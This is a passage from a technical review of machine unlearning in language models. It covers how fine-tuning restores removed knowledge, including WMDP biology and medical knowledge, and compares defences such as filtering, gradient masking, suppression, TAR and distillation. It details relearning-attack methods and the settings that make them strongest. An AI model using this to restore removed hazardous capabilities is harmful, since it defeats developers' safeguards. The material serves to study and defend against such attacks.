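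Both attacks recovered more than 70% of the missing names and titles when unlearning had been brief. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, and more fine-tuning didn't always help. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 steps. The book titles are the stronger evidence because they were invented for TOFU, while web pretraining data mentions Hermione Granger in many places that the forget set didn't cover.

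Hu and colleagues also recovered unlearned knowledge of dangerous biology by fine-tuning on paragraphs of general background based on public articles. They checked that the paragraphs didn't answer the questions directly. But GPT-4 scored the answers for relevance, and an unlearned model that produces gibberish may score higher after fine-tuning because it becomes coherent again. Comparing it with a model never taught the biology, or one with unrelated damage, would have shown how much of the gain came from restored coherence.

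They attribute this to a correlation between the fine-tuning text and the removed text. In a simplified experiment, they varied how strongly two keywords were correlated in the training data. The stronger the correlation, the more easily retraining on one keyword brought back the other. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a theory that would explain this, in which unlearning changes what the model outputs but leaves the underlying association in place. The theory covers only knowledge added by fine-tuning, because its description of training doesn't hold for pretraining.

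#### The case for sentence form

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that similar sentences do more than a shared topic to bring back removed knowledge. In earlier results on the BLUR benchmark, more knowledge returned when the fine-tuning text was closer to the removed subject. Those experiments trained for one full pass over each text, so larger sets got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score at any step, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much knowledge as descriptions of the characters.

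Then they compared topic and sentence form directly in TOFU. A model forgot ten authors, and the test was whether it could again give an author's full name when told where and when the author was born. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. They measured the similarity of two sentences as

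similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits that turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set about different authors and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

With all three unlearning methods, fine-tuning on questions about other authors recovered more names than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on questions about other authors restored the names within a few steps, while questions about the same authors recovered none, however long the fine-tuning lasted. This is more surprising because the set about the same authors contained the missing names.

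Hu and colleagues' result with the book titles doesn't contradict this, because their fine-tuning questions were about the same authors and also asked about books. Their design could not separate the two explanations.

#### What would separate the two explanations

The two sets in Yoon and colleagues' experiment differ in more than topic and form. The questions about other authors ask for a full name, as the test does, while the questions about the same authors reverse the test by giving the name and asking for the birthplace. The questions about other authors also come from the retain set, while those about the same authors come from the forget set, which unlearning had just disrupted. Siddiqui and colleagues' results suggest that familiar retain data is particularly good at reversing unlearning.

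An artificial world can vary these features separately. Suppose the model learns employers and birthplaces in two wordings each, one of which begins "According to the register". The experimenter makes it forget some people's employers in the register wording, then trains separate copies on three sets of retained facts:

| Fine-tuning facts | Same people | Same kind of fact | Same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
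| Birthplaces of the same people, in the other wording | Yes | No | No |
| Employers of other people, in the other wording | No | Yes | No |
| Birthplaces of other people, in the register wording | No | No | Yes |

If recovery depends on sentence form, training on the last set should restore the most employers. If the second set restores the most, recovery depends on training the model to give that kind of answer, whatever the wording. Every copy should train for the same number of steps, and so should a model that was never taught the employers.

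Yoon and colleagues have further evidence that sentence form explains why the knowledge returns. When they paraphrased the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, which left its topic unchanged, much less knowledge came back. But paraphrasing also made the model forget faster and did less harm to its other abilities, so the unlearning may have been more thorough in general. Under either explanation, paraphrasing is a useful precaution for developers and takes little effort.

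Neither explanation fits the "lorem ipsum" filler text well. It shares no English grammar with the Harry Potter questions. Yoon and colleagues point out that it is about as similar to the questions as the other sets are, but their measure counts matching characters and would score any two strings of similar length as somewhat similar. Some of the recovery probably comes from training of any kind, as in the toy network, with similar text adding to it.

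### Facts that return through shared entities

In the knowledge-graph embeddings that Fazel and colleagues tested, one can trace how a removed fact returns almost number by number. In TransE, the simplest type, a fact counts as likely if the first entity's vector (its list of numbers) plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's vector. For example, "Mary works at Acme" counts as likely if the vector for Mary plus the vector for "works at" is close to the vector for Acme.

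An unlearning method makes the model forget where Mary works by moving the vectors for Mary and Acme. But the model also uses Mary's vector for the fact that she lives in Springfield, and the moved vector fits that fact less well. When the owner of the graph later trains the model on current facts, including Mary's home, training repairs the fit by moving her vector back, which also restores the fact about her employer. A model that was never taught where Mary works has no such edit to undo. Fazel and colleagues found that the relation vectors contributed little to the recovery of removed facts.

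In these experiments, models first unlearned 10% of the facts in two public knowledge graphs, FB15k-237 and CoDEx-L, and then continued training on retained facts and some new ones. On FB15k-237, the model unlearned with GraphDPO, an existing method, at first looked nearly as good as the model never taught the removed facts. With further training, its excess recovery was about as large as the amount GraphDPO had removed.

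#### Predicting the return

Fazel and colleagues' own method predicts this repair and takes it into account during unlearning. The prediction has five steps:

1. Sample facts that later training is likely to include. These are retained facts about the edited entities, plus plausible invented facts in place of new ones that the developer can't foresee.
2. For each sampled fact i, calculate rᵢ, how much worse it fits than in the original model. If it fits no worse, rᵢ is zero.
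3. Calculate φᵢ, how strongly its score responds to a small change in each number in the entity vectors.
4. Find the shift Δ in those vectors that makes ½ Σ (rᵢ + φᵢ·Δ)² + ½ σ‖Δ‖² as small as possible.
5. Apply the shift and see how likely each forgotten fact now looks.

The first sum in step 4 is the misfit that would remain after the shift if scores changed in a straight line. Because the prediction is linearised in this way, the method can solve for it directly without simulating the training. The second term penalises large shifts, because real training stops before it has repaired everything. A larger σ represents shorter training. The method then adjusts the entity vectors until each forgotten fact looks false both before and after the predicted shift.

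The solution also shows which edits last. Along a direction in which the sampled facts respond with strength λ, the share of an edit that survives is

share surviving = σ / (λ + σ)

With σ = 1, only 10% of the change made by unlearning survives where λ = 9, but about 91% does where λ = 0.1. Unlearning should therefore use directions that later training barely changes. Xiao and colleagues' filters follow the same principle in language models.

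#### How much it helps

Compared with the better of two existing methods, this approach reduced excess recovery by 46% to 63% on FB15k-237 and by 50% to 82% on CoDEx-L, depending on the type of embedding. It also preserved the retained facts better. But under the most damaging training settings, excess recovery was still between 10% and 72% of the knowledge the method was supposed to erase.

Defences designed for neural networks did worse. Adding three of them to GraphDPO reduced its excess recovery by at most 11%. In a separate comparison of unlearning objectives, the random-noise method that had protected Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers was the only alternative that did no better than plain forgetting. This result supports Chen and colleagues' objection to distance as a general rule. But their remedy can't be used here, because forgotten facts share entity vectors with retained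 ones and later training changes all of those vectors.

The calculation is practical because each fact involves only three vectors, whereas in a language model every fact passes through most of the weights. Forgotten knowledge may also return by a different route. In a graph, new facts about the same entity restore a forgotten fact, but in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, training on the same authors sometimes restored nothing. In both cases, knowledge may return when later training relies on whatever the unlearning disturbed. In the graph this is an entity's vector, and in the language model it may be whatever the model uses to answer a type of question.

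### Unrelated tasks and training for invariance

Xu, Yue and colleagues (*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, 2026) fine-tuned unlearned language models with 6 and 7 billion parameters on equal amounts of different kinds of data. The forget set restored performance fastest, while retain data and unrelated text restored it more slowly. They sorted the outcomes by whether the knowledge returned and whether unlearning also damaged performance on the retain set. Lasting removal without wider damage was very rare. When repeated unlearning at high learning rates prevented recovery, it usually ruined the model.

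Their definition of reversible forgetting does not include a comparison with a model that was never taught the forget set. That comparison matters less for the results with unrelated text, since a never-taught model could hardly learn the forget set from such text.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore nearly all of a model's ability to reproduce removed text. They used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the text to be forgotten as examples of bad answers, to remove BBC news articles from a model. Its score for reproducing the articles word for word fell from 58.4 to 2.5. They then fine-tuned the model on WinoGrande, a set of short puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to. The puzzles can't have taught the model the wording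 of the articles, but its score rose to 57.3.

With RMU, the choice of fine-tuning task made almost no difference to how much knowledge returned. Wang and colleagues used RMU to remove the WMDP biology knowledge from Zephyr, then fine-tuned the model on six tasks, including school mathematics, news classification and film reviews. Fine-tuning on each one raised biology accuracy from 32% to an average of 58% or 59%, compared with 64% before unlearning. The tasks' topics have little in common with the biology questions, and their wording varies widely, so neither of the explanations tested in TOFU accounts for the recovery. How easily unrelated training reverses unlearning may depend more on the unlearning method than on the training text.

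Their remedy is to make the model less responsive to later fine-tuning while it is unlearning. They add a penalty based on an unrelated task:

Loss = unlearning loss + λ × (slope of the task loss with respect to w, at w = 1)²

Here w is a dummy number that multiplies the model's outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the slope is zero, making the outputs slightly larger or smaller would not improve performance on the task. This is meant to make fine-tuning less likely to undo the unlearning. Real fine-tuning can change a model in far more ways than scaling its outputs, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

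| Unlearning method | Biology accuracy before fine-tuning | Average during fine-tuning on six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32% | 58% |
| RMU with invariance penalty | 32% | 35% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% |
| NPO with invariance penalty | 44% | 44% |

(Wang and colleagues report 1 minus these accuracies, so their "robust accuracy" for RMU rises from 0.42 to 0.65.) The penalty used only the school mathematics problems, but the protection extended to the other five tasks. Adding more tasks to the penalty didn't help. The protected models learned the new tasks about as well as the others, so the penalty doesn't work by blocking fine-tuning altogether.

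Wang and colleagues also compared the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning moved the weights. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It was −0.41 for ordinary NPO and 0.09 for NPO with the penalty. The negative value means that fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning, much as it did in the toy network.

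TAR, an older defence, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. It protected an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the six tasks as well as NPO with the invariance penalty did, but took 7,442 minutes to train instead of 118.

The penalty gives less protection when the later training includes the removed material. After one pass through 60 examples from the forget set, the model unlearned with ordinary RMU returned to 64% accuracy, its level before unlearning. With the invariance penalty, it reached 46%. With sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights whose forget-set loss stays high even if the weights change slightly, it reached 40%.

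## Fine-tuning directly on the removed subject

Anyone who downloads a restricted model can train it on the exact subject its developer removed. A capable model can learn almost any subject from enough text, so testers measure how much text the model needs.

They first choose a finish line, usually the loss of an unrestricted model on held-out text about the subject. They then fine-tune the restricted model on other text about that subject and record

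T = number of forget-subject tokens needed to bring the loss down to the finish line

As in other relearning tests, a comparison model gets the same fine-tuning. In these studies it is usually one trained on data with the subject filtered out, so it is close to a model that was never taught the subject.

On this test, restrictions that developers build in during pretraining have held up much better than unlearning applied to a finished model.

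### Confining the subject to weights that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues use a form of localisation they call selective gradient masking. In the model they trained on English and Spanish stories, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units in every layer for the forget set, then deleted those heads and units after training.

For forget text, the program calculates an update for every weight and then discards the updates to the ordinary weights. For retain text, it sets the reserved weights to zero before the model makes its prediction. The activations they produce are also zero, so the reserved weights receive no update. For unlabelled text, the program updates every weight.

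Cloud and colleagues' original gradient routing blocked the error signals flowing back through the ordinary units, rather than the updates to those units' weights. Blocking the signal at a unit stops updates to the weights leading into it, but forget text can still train the weights leading out of it, and those weights remain after the deletion. Earlier layers also lose part of the signal they normally learn from. On the stories, Shilov and colleagues' version removed more Spanish and preserved more English than the original at every mislabelling rate they tried.

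#### Spanish stories with missing labels

The stories contained 466 million tokens in English and 718 million in Spanish translation. Shilov and colleagues labelled a quarter of the English as retain text and left the rest unlabelled. They mixed a chosen share of the Spanish into the unlabelled text to simulate a classifier that misses some of the text it should flag.

With 1% of the Spanish hidden, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never read any. Filtering that missed the same 1% left the model better at Spanish. Masking also made the model learn English more slowly. Its final English loss was roughly what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

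To see why missing labels did so little harm, Shilov and colleagues turned off the masks after training and measured how strongly text in each language would change each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, even without a label, which is direct evidence of the absorption that Cloud and colleagues had proposed. But English text produced only slightly larger updates to the ordinary weights than Spanish text did, so size alone can't explain why those weights learned so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters too.

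Leakage, the equivalent exposure per unlabelled Spanish token, fell steadily as the model grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it was between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. A larger reserve can't be the reason, because the number of reserved MLP units stayed at 64 while the layers grew, so their share fell from one eighth to one thirty-second. But the larger models were also trained on more text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of training text. It also covers only an eightfold range of sizes, all far smaller than the models people use.

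The deletion did not remove the Spanish information in the embeddings. These were not among the reserved weights, and both languages trained them because Spanish uses many tokens that English doesn't. A relearning test would show whether the embeddings help the masked model relearn Spanish faster. Shilov and colleagues ran their relearning test only on Wikipedia, although the story world offered a cleaner comparison, with a model trained without Spanish.

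#### Biology on Wikipedia

For the larger test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own topic classifier to label the articles. Biology was the forget set. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They also applied RMU to a model trained on all the articles. Then they fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of the unrestricted model.

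| Restriction | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7-billion-token training set, or about 137 million tokens. The masked model and both filtered models therefore needed well over half as much biology text as Wikipedia contains, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. The RMU model needed an amount equal to about a tenth of Wikipedia's biology text, so it had kept a great deal of its biology knowledge.

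The small differences among the other three are less meaningful. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so masking's advantage over weak filtering may be a single measurement interval. In a comparison with a filtered model of equal general ability, the masked model's biology loss also fell faster before the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues think this suggests that masking removed some biology knowledge only superficially.

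They also calculated that an unrestricted model would need about 1% of the full training run's compute to match the masked model's biology loss, and 4% or 5% to match the filtered models' losses. By that measure masking looks at least four times as effective as filtering, yet it barely changed the amount of text needed to relearn biology, so a high loss before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how much text relearning will take.

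Masking set back the model's general knowledge by the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute. It set back knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment by 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one.

### Leaving the subject out

#### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest attack of this kind. They fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, making two passes through the papers that accompany the biology questions of *The WMDP Benchmark*. By their count, the longest attack in ten earlier studies of the same subject was 3,000 steps, and most were much shorter.

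The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning better than models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that pushes the activations on forget text away from their original direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking as well, but left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged. (Filtered models can still use such facts when the prompt supplies them.)

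O'Brien and colleagues fixed the length of the attack at 305 million tokens and tracked accuracy on questions throughout the run. "Resistant up to 300 million tokens" therefore doesn't mean that the knowledge came back at 300 million.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of the 1,273 original questions right, and three other language models answered 405 of them correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% or 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Filtering therefore lowered accuracy by about nine points in total, and the test's margin of error is about three points.

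Fine-tuning can also raise the score without teaching any facts. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the last stage of training, hoping to make the models more resistant. The false documents often raised the scores instead, perhaps because familiarity with biological language makes it easier to guess well. Tests without answer options are less prone to this problem, and they also used one.

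#### Token filtering

Removing a whole document also removes its harmless sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They wanted the model to lose medical knowledge but keep related subjects, the closest of which was biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in educational web pages. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

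The best-known result from this work is a 7,000-fold slowdown in a model with 1.8 billion parameters, using placeholders. It is easy to mistake for resistance to fine-tuning, but Rathi and Radford measured it before any fine-tuning:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

The model trained on filtered text predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Shilov and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for biology on Wikipedia.

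The figure of 7,000 is also less certain than it looks. These models read text in proportion to their size, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The matching unfiltered model would have about

1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters

but the smallest model in the series had 61 million. The estimate therefore probably depends on extending a trend line beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained.

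They tested resistance separately, by fine-tuning on medical papers from PubMed until the loss matched that of the unfiltered model. This took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after token filtering without placeholders, and 13 times as many after token filtering with placeholders. Token filtering with placeholders was thus about nine times as resistant as document filtering, a much smaller gap than the 230-fold difference between their slowdowns. As models grew, undoing each restriction took a smaller share of the original training compute, and this share fell fastest for RMU.

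### Training against the subject throughout pretraining

Filtered documents can also serve as examples of what the model should not learn. In Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, medicine is again the forget subject. A classifier ranked web documents by medical content, and the experimenters removed the highest-ranked ones until they had taken out 20% of all tokens. From the most clearly medical quarter of what they removed, they built a set for suppression. Training then alternates between two kinds of step:

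- Ordinary steps lower the loss on the filtered text.
- After every 50 ordinary steps, one suppression step raises the loss on medical text by gradient ascent, at five times the current learning rate (three times in the largest model).

This adds about 2% to the training compute. To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on PubMed until it matched an unfiltered model's loss. Their RMU model differs from the one in the Wikipedia test because they applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered text.

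| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Filtering and RMU | Token filtering | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

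With suppression, the largest model needed 20 times as much text to relearn the removed subject. General loss hardly changed, but performance on biology questions fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

Timing appears to matter more than the choice of loss. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the finished filtered model, using the same medical documents. Relearning then took only about 5% more text than after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times as much when suppression ran throughout pretraining. The comparison is imperfect because the version applied after pretraining had an extra term protecting general text and raised the medical loss much less. Within pretraining, however, starting suppression 60% of the way through gave somewhat more resistance than starting at the beginning, but harmed biology performance more.

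#### What the finish line measures

All these numbers are very small in absolute terms. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest filtered model reached the target in two or three steps and the suppressed one in about 51. Three steps seem too few to teach a model medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models on medical questions. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on the right answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning, and 1.54 above once it had matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text. Fine-tuning had not made it any better at medical questions, so it had probably learned the style of journal articles instead. Neither model had seen much of that style in educational web pages.

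The suppressed model's loss on the same questions was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's when fine-tuning ended. Its loss on general questions had risen from 0.28 to 0.71 above the unfiltered model's, so undoing the suppression also reduced its general ability somewhat.

A tester can avoid much of this problem by giving the unrestricted model the same fine-tuning, so that it learns the style too, and using its loss afterwards as the target. In an artificial world, scoring only the facts is even simpler.

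### Slower than a model that never learned the subject

A model that was never taught the subject already represents perfect removal, so a model that takes 20 times as long to relearn it can't know any less. The extra tokens measure resistance to training. They support a claim that the knowledge takes a lot of training to restore, but don't show that the weights no longer contain it.

Part of the 20-fold difference may arise because suppression removed some of what filtering let through. A filtered model has usually learned a little of the subject. Glarou and Jaggi's filter caught 99% of medical documents, and biology pages mention medicine too. Token filtering targets the same remaining material and doubled the text needed in their largest model, which gives a rough idea of how much of the difference this could explain.

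The suppressed model may even contain more information about medicine than the filtered one, because it was trained on the documents that the filter removed. Gradient ascent changes the weights in a way that depends on the text, just as ordinary training does. In the 521-million-parameter model, suppression left the PubMed loss 11.1 above the unfiltered model's. Adding the unfiltered model's own loss brings the total above 11.5, the loss from guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens. Like accuracy far below chance, this suggests that training pushed the model away from the right answers. A model can do this badly without detailed knowledge, though, by avoiding medical vocabulary in general.

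A high starting loss doesn't explain slow relearning, however. Optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, keep running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps. When both kinds of step shared one set of averages in a 224-million-parameter model, the PubMed loss rose by 25.2 instead of 8.1, but resistance fell from 3.4 to 2.5 times that of filtering. Most of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps. RMU also produces a high loss that collapses almost at once. Something about how the weights are arranged must slow relearning, but Glarou and Jaggi leave open what it is.

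An experiment in an artificial world could settle how much of the effect is resistance. A model would learn about invented people without ever reading their birth cities. The experimenter would apply suppression steps to sentences that give each person a wrong city, then teach the model the right ones. The model never knew the right cities, so if it learns them more slowly than a model that had no suppression, the delay is entirely resistance. Teaching both models another kind of fact, such as employers, would show whether the suppression had slowed learning in general.

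### Why token counts don't carry over between studies

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Fine-tuning text | End of the test | Document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Wikipedia, half biology | Unrestricted model's biology loss | 85 or 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | PubMed | Unrestricted model's PubMed loss | 0.10 million tokens |
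| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | PubMed | Unrestricted model's PubMed loss | 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology papers | Fixed length of 305 million tokens | No count |

Filtering appears to be over 800 times as resistant in the Wikipedia test as in the PubMed test, but much of this difference comes from how the tests were designed. One step of the Wikipedia fine-tuning contains about 260,000 biology tokens, so even a model that reached the target in a single step would score higher on resistance than the filtered model did on PubMed. The filtered Wikipedia models had also already learned the style of encyclopaedia articles, so they could reach the target only by learning biology, whereas the filtered web models could make quick progress by learning how medical papers are written.

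The target loss is also harder to reach in the Wikipedia test, because the unrestricted model that sets it had trained on the same kind of text used in the test. In the PubMed test, filtering had raised the largest model's loss by only 0.21, so there was little to make up.

Ratios within a study are safer, but they don't carry over reliably either. Rathi and Radford found token filtering with placeholders about nine times as resistant as document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi found it only about twice as resistant, using the same subject and source of training text. The models differed in size, and Glarou and Jaggi set their document filter to miss less. In the Wikipedia test, relearning after RMU took about a sixth as much text as relearning after weak filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, it took one and a half times as much as relearning after filtering, but RMU had been applied to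 a model that was already filtered. Comparing two ratios therefore requires checking the baseline each study used.

### How strong the attack has to be

The number of tokens an attack uses to relearn the removed subject is only an upper bound on the number required, because a better attack may need fewer. Measuring relearning therefore includes searching for good training settings.

#### Learning rates and optimisers

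A learning rate that is too low slows training, and one that is too high may prevent it from ever reaching the target. Glarou and Jaggi tried a range of rates for each model and kept the one that reached the target fastest. They also checked that the next lower and next higher rates did worse, so the best rate wasn't at the edge of the range.

Each model needs its own search for the attacker's best learning rate. Among their models trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser, the suppressed ones relearned fastest at twice the learning rate that worked best for the filtered ones. Using the filtered model's best rate for both would have made suppression look more resistant to relearning than it was. Shilov and colleagues report no search over the attacker's learning rate, so a tuned attack might need fewer than 92 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate for their long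 runs.

The speed of fine-tuning also depends on the optimiser. Glarou and Jaggi trained their main models with Muon, a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole, and fine-tuning those models with AdamW was slower. A tester who knows only AdamW could mistake the effect of this mismatch for resistance to fine-tuning. The original training also affects the result. With 113 million parameters, the filtered model needed 0.13 million tokens of fine-tuning when both stages used Muon and 0.27 million when both used AdamW.

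#### Full or low-rank fine-tuning

Either full fine-tuning or LoRA may be the stronger attack, because LoRA limits each change to the model, which can weaken the attack but can also keep training from damaging the model. O'Brien and colleagues ran two attacks of each kind and reported the average of all four. That average doesn't measure the risk a developer faces, since someone trying to restore the knowledge would keep the best of the four models. Testers should report the strongest attack and show results for the two kinds separately.

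#### Seeds

Glarou and Jaggi repeated most of their fine-tuning with three random seeds, which changed only the order of the PubMed text. They pretrained each model once. The repeats therefore show how much the attacker's results vary with the order of the text, but not how much they would vary if the developer pretrained the model again. The rise in resistance from 3 to 20 times that of filtering is based on four pretrained models, the largest of which had a different suppression strength.

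Pretraining in an artificial world takes little enough compute to repeat with several seeds. A tester who searches over settings should choose them on one set of seeds and report the result on another, to avoid mistaking a lucky run for a strong attack.

#### Tamper-resistance training and its audits

The TAR defence simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model's original weights to make each attack less effective. The risk is that the model may become resistant to little beyond the simulated attacks.

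According to Glarou and Jaggi, an audit by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that stronger fine-tuning settings could greatly reduce the durability claimed in earlier work. O'Brien and colleagues cite this audit and a second one by Zora Che and colleagues, in which TAR also struggled to resist fine-tuning. Both audits found that TAR made the models' writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison for these reasons and because it takes a lot of compute to run.

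The original tests of TAR were not especially small. According to O'Brien and colleagues, they ran for up to 500 steps, with batches of up to 128 examples. The audit by Qi and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps and batches of up to 64, and some of its runs were much longer than a successful attack required. If each study combined its maximum steps and batch size in the same run, the largest runs in both processed the same number of examples. The audit's attacks therefore probably succeeded more because of their settings than their length.

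Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to models that had learned the subject, as did Rathi and Radford, and in both cases fine-tuning quickly undid it. RMU was in effect a positive control, but this check is easy to pass because RMU is easy to undo. For a method designed to resist fine-tuning, a better control is a model that holds the knowledge and has been through the same resistance training.

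## Distillation as a remedy and as a route back

Fine-tuning quickly undoes most unlearning. Filtering resists it better, but requires labelling the pretraining data and training a new model on what remains. Distillation could give a developer some of filtering's resistance with far less labelling, because a student model learns only from its teacher's outputs. If the teacher no longer shows some knowledge, the student may never acquire it. However, the outputs may still contain traces of that knowledge, and the student could learn from them.

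### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

In the oracle-matching experiment, a student with random starting weights imitated a never-taught model and then relearned slowly. A real developer has no never-taught model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues tried the same thing with an unlearned model as the teacher. Their method, Unlearn-and-Distill, has two steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model.
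2. Train a new model with the same architecture and random starting weights to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities.

The second step used the same text as the original training, including the Korean or the multiplication, but nobody had to label it. Only the unlearning step needed labels. Lee and colleagues put the labelled share at less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in the language world. (Two of the methods ran for 100 steps with four passages of up to 2,048 tokens per step, which could come to 0.04%, but that is still tiny.)

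With all three unlearning methods (gradient difference, entropy maximisation and RMU), the distilled model relearned more slowly in both worlds than the unlearned model it came from. In some cases it relearned almost as slowly as the model that was never taught the knowledge.

The results depended on the teacher. Entropy maximisation raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about what a model would get by guessing evenly among the 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Its loss on English rose by only 0.05. A student imitating this teacher could learn English but almost no Korean.

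RMU did worse than entropy maximisation in the arithmetic world. The original model answered about 87% of problems correctly, both in addition and subtraction and in multiplication and division. After entropy maximisation, accuracy was 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. After RMU, it was 62% and 6.8%. No learning rate gave RMU a good result on both. At a lower rate, accuracy was 76% on addition and subtraction but 23% on multiplication and division, and at a higher rate the figures were 52% and 3.5%. The student distilled from the RMU teacher relearned multiplication faster than the other students, but more slowly than the RMU model.

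Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher balances forgetting and retention poorly, but their experiment doesn't show which of the two matters. *DUET* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method based on distillation, offers some evidence. When the student imitated all the outputs of a teacher badly damaged by gradient ascent, it forgot poorly and lost much of its general knowledge. When it imitated only the teacher's outputs on the forget set, it forgot more but still did worse on every measure than with DUET's usual teacher.

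#### Is this filtering by another name?

In the online discussion of Lee and colleagues' work, one critic argued that an RMU model behaves roughly like a filter, producing noise on text it classifies as harmful and otherwise predicting as before. A developer could use the same few labels to train a small classifier and skip any pretraining data it flags, so the saving in labels would have little to do with unlearning.

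Lee and colleagues replied that an unlearned model's predictions probably also change slightly on harmless text and that these changes may matter, but they had not tested this. The objection is good, since the filters in earlier sections also relied on classifiers. Settling it would require comparing a classifier and an unlearning method that are given the same labels.

### UNDO: damaging the model and repairing it

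Unlearn-and-Distill trains a whole new model, which is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model and uses distillation to repair it. The damage follows the formula

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × noise

where the suppressed weights are those of the unlearned model and the noise consists of random values like those that a new model starts with. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage, and β sets the size of the noise.

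Take a weight of 0.50, a noise value of 0.20 and β = 0.1, the setting in most of the experiments:

- With α = 0.2, the new weight is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.404.
- With α = 0.6, it is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212.

At α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from scratch. In between, most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. Lee and colleagues found that α mattered much more than β, and that shrinking without noise could also work.

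Shrinking the weights removes no information by itself, because anyone who knows α can divide by 1 − α to recover the original weights. If the knowledge disappears, it must do so during the repair, when the model is trained to match the teacher's outputs and isn't trained to recover anything else.

#### What the robustness costs

The repair ends when the student regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues then fine-tune it on the forget set and calculate

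robustness = (UNDO score − unlearned score) / (never-taught score − unlearned score)

where all three scores are forget-set performance after the same relearning attack. Suppose the unlearned model climbs back to 80%, the never-taught model reaches 50% and the UNDO model reaches 62%. The robustness is then (62 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.6. Their measure of compute is the number of training steps UNDO takes, divided by the number it takes to train the never-taught model.

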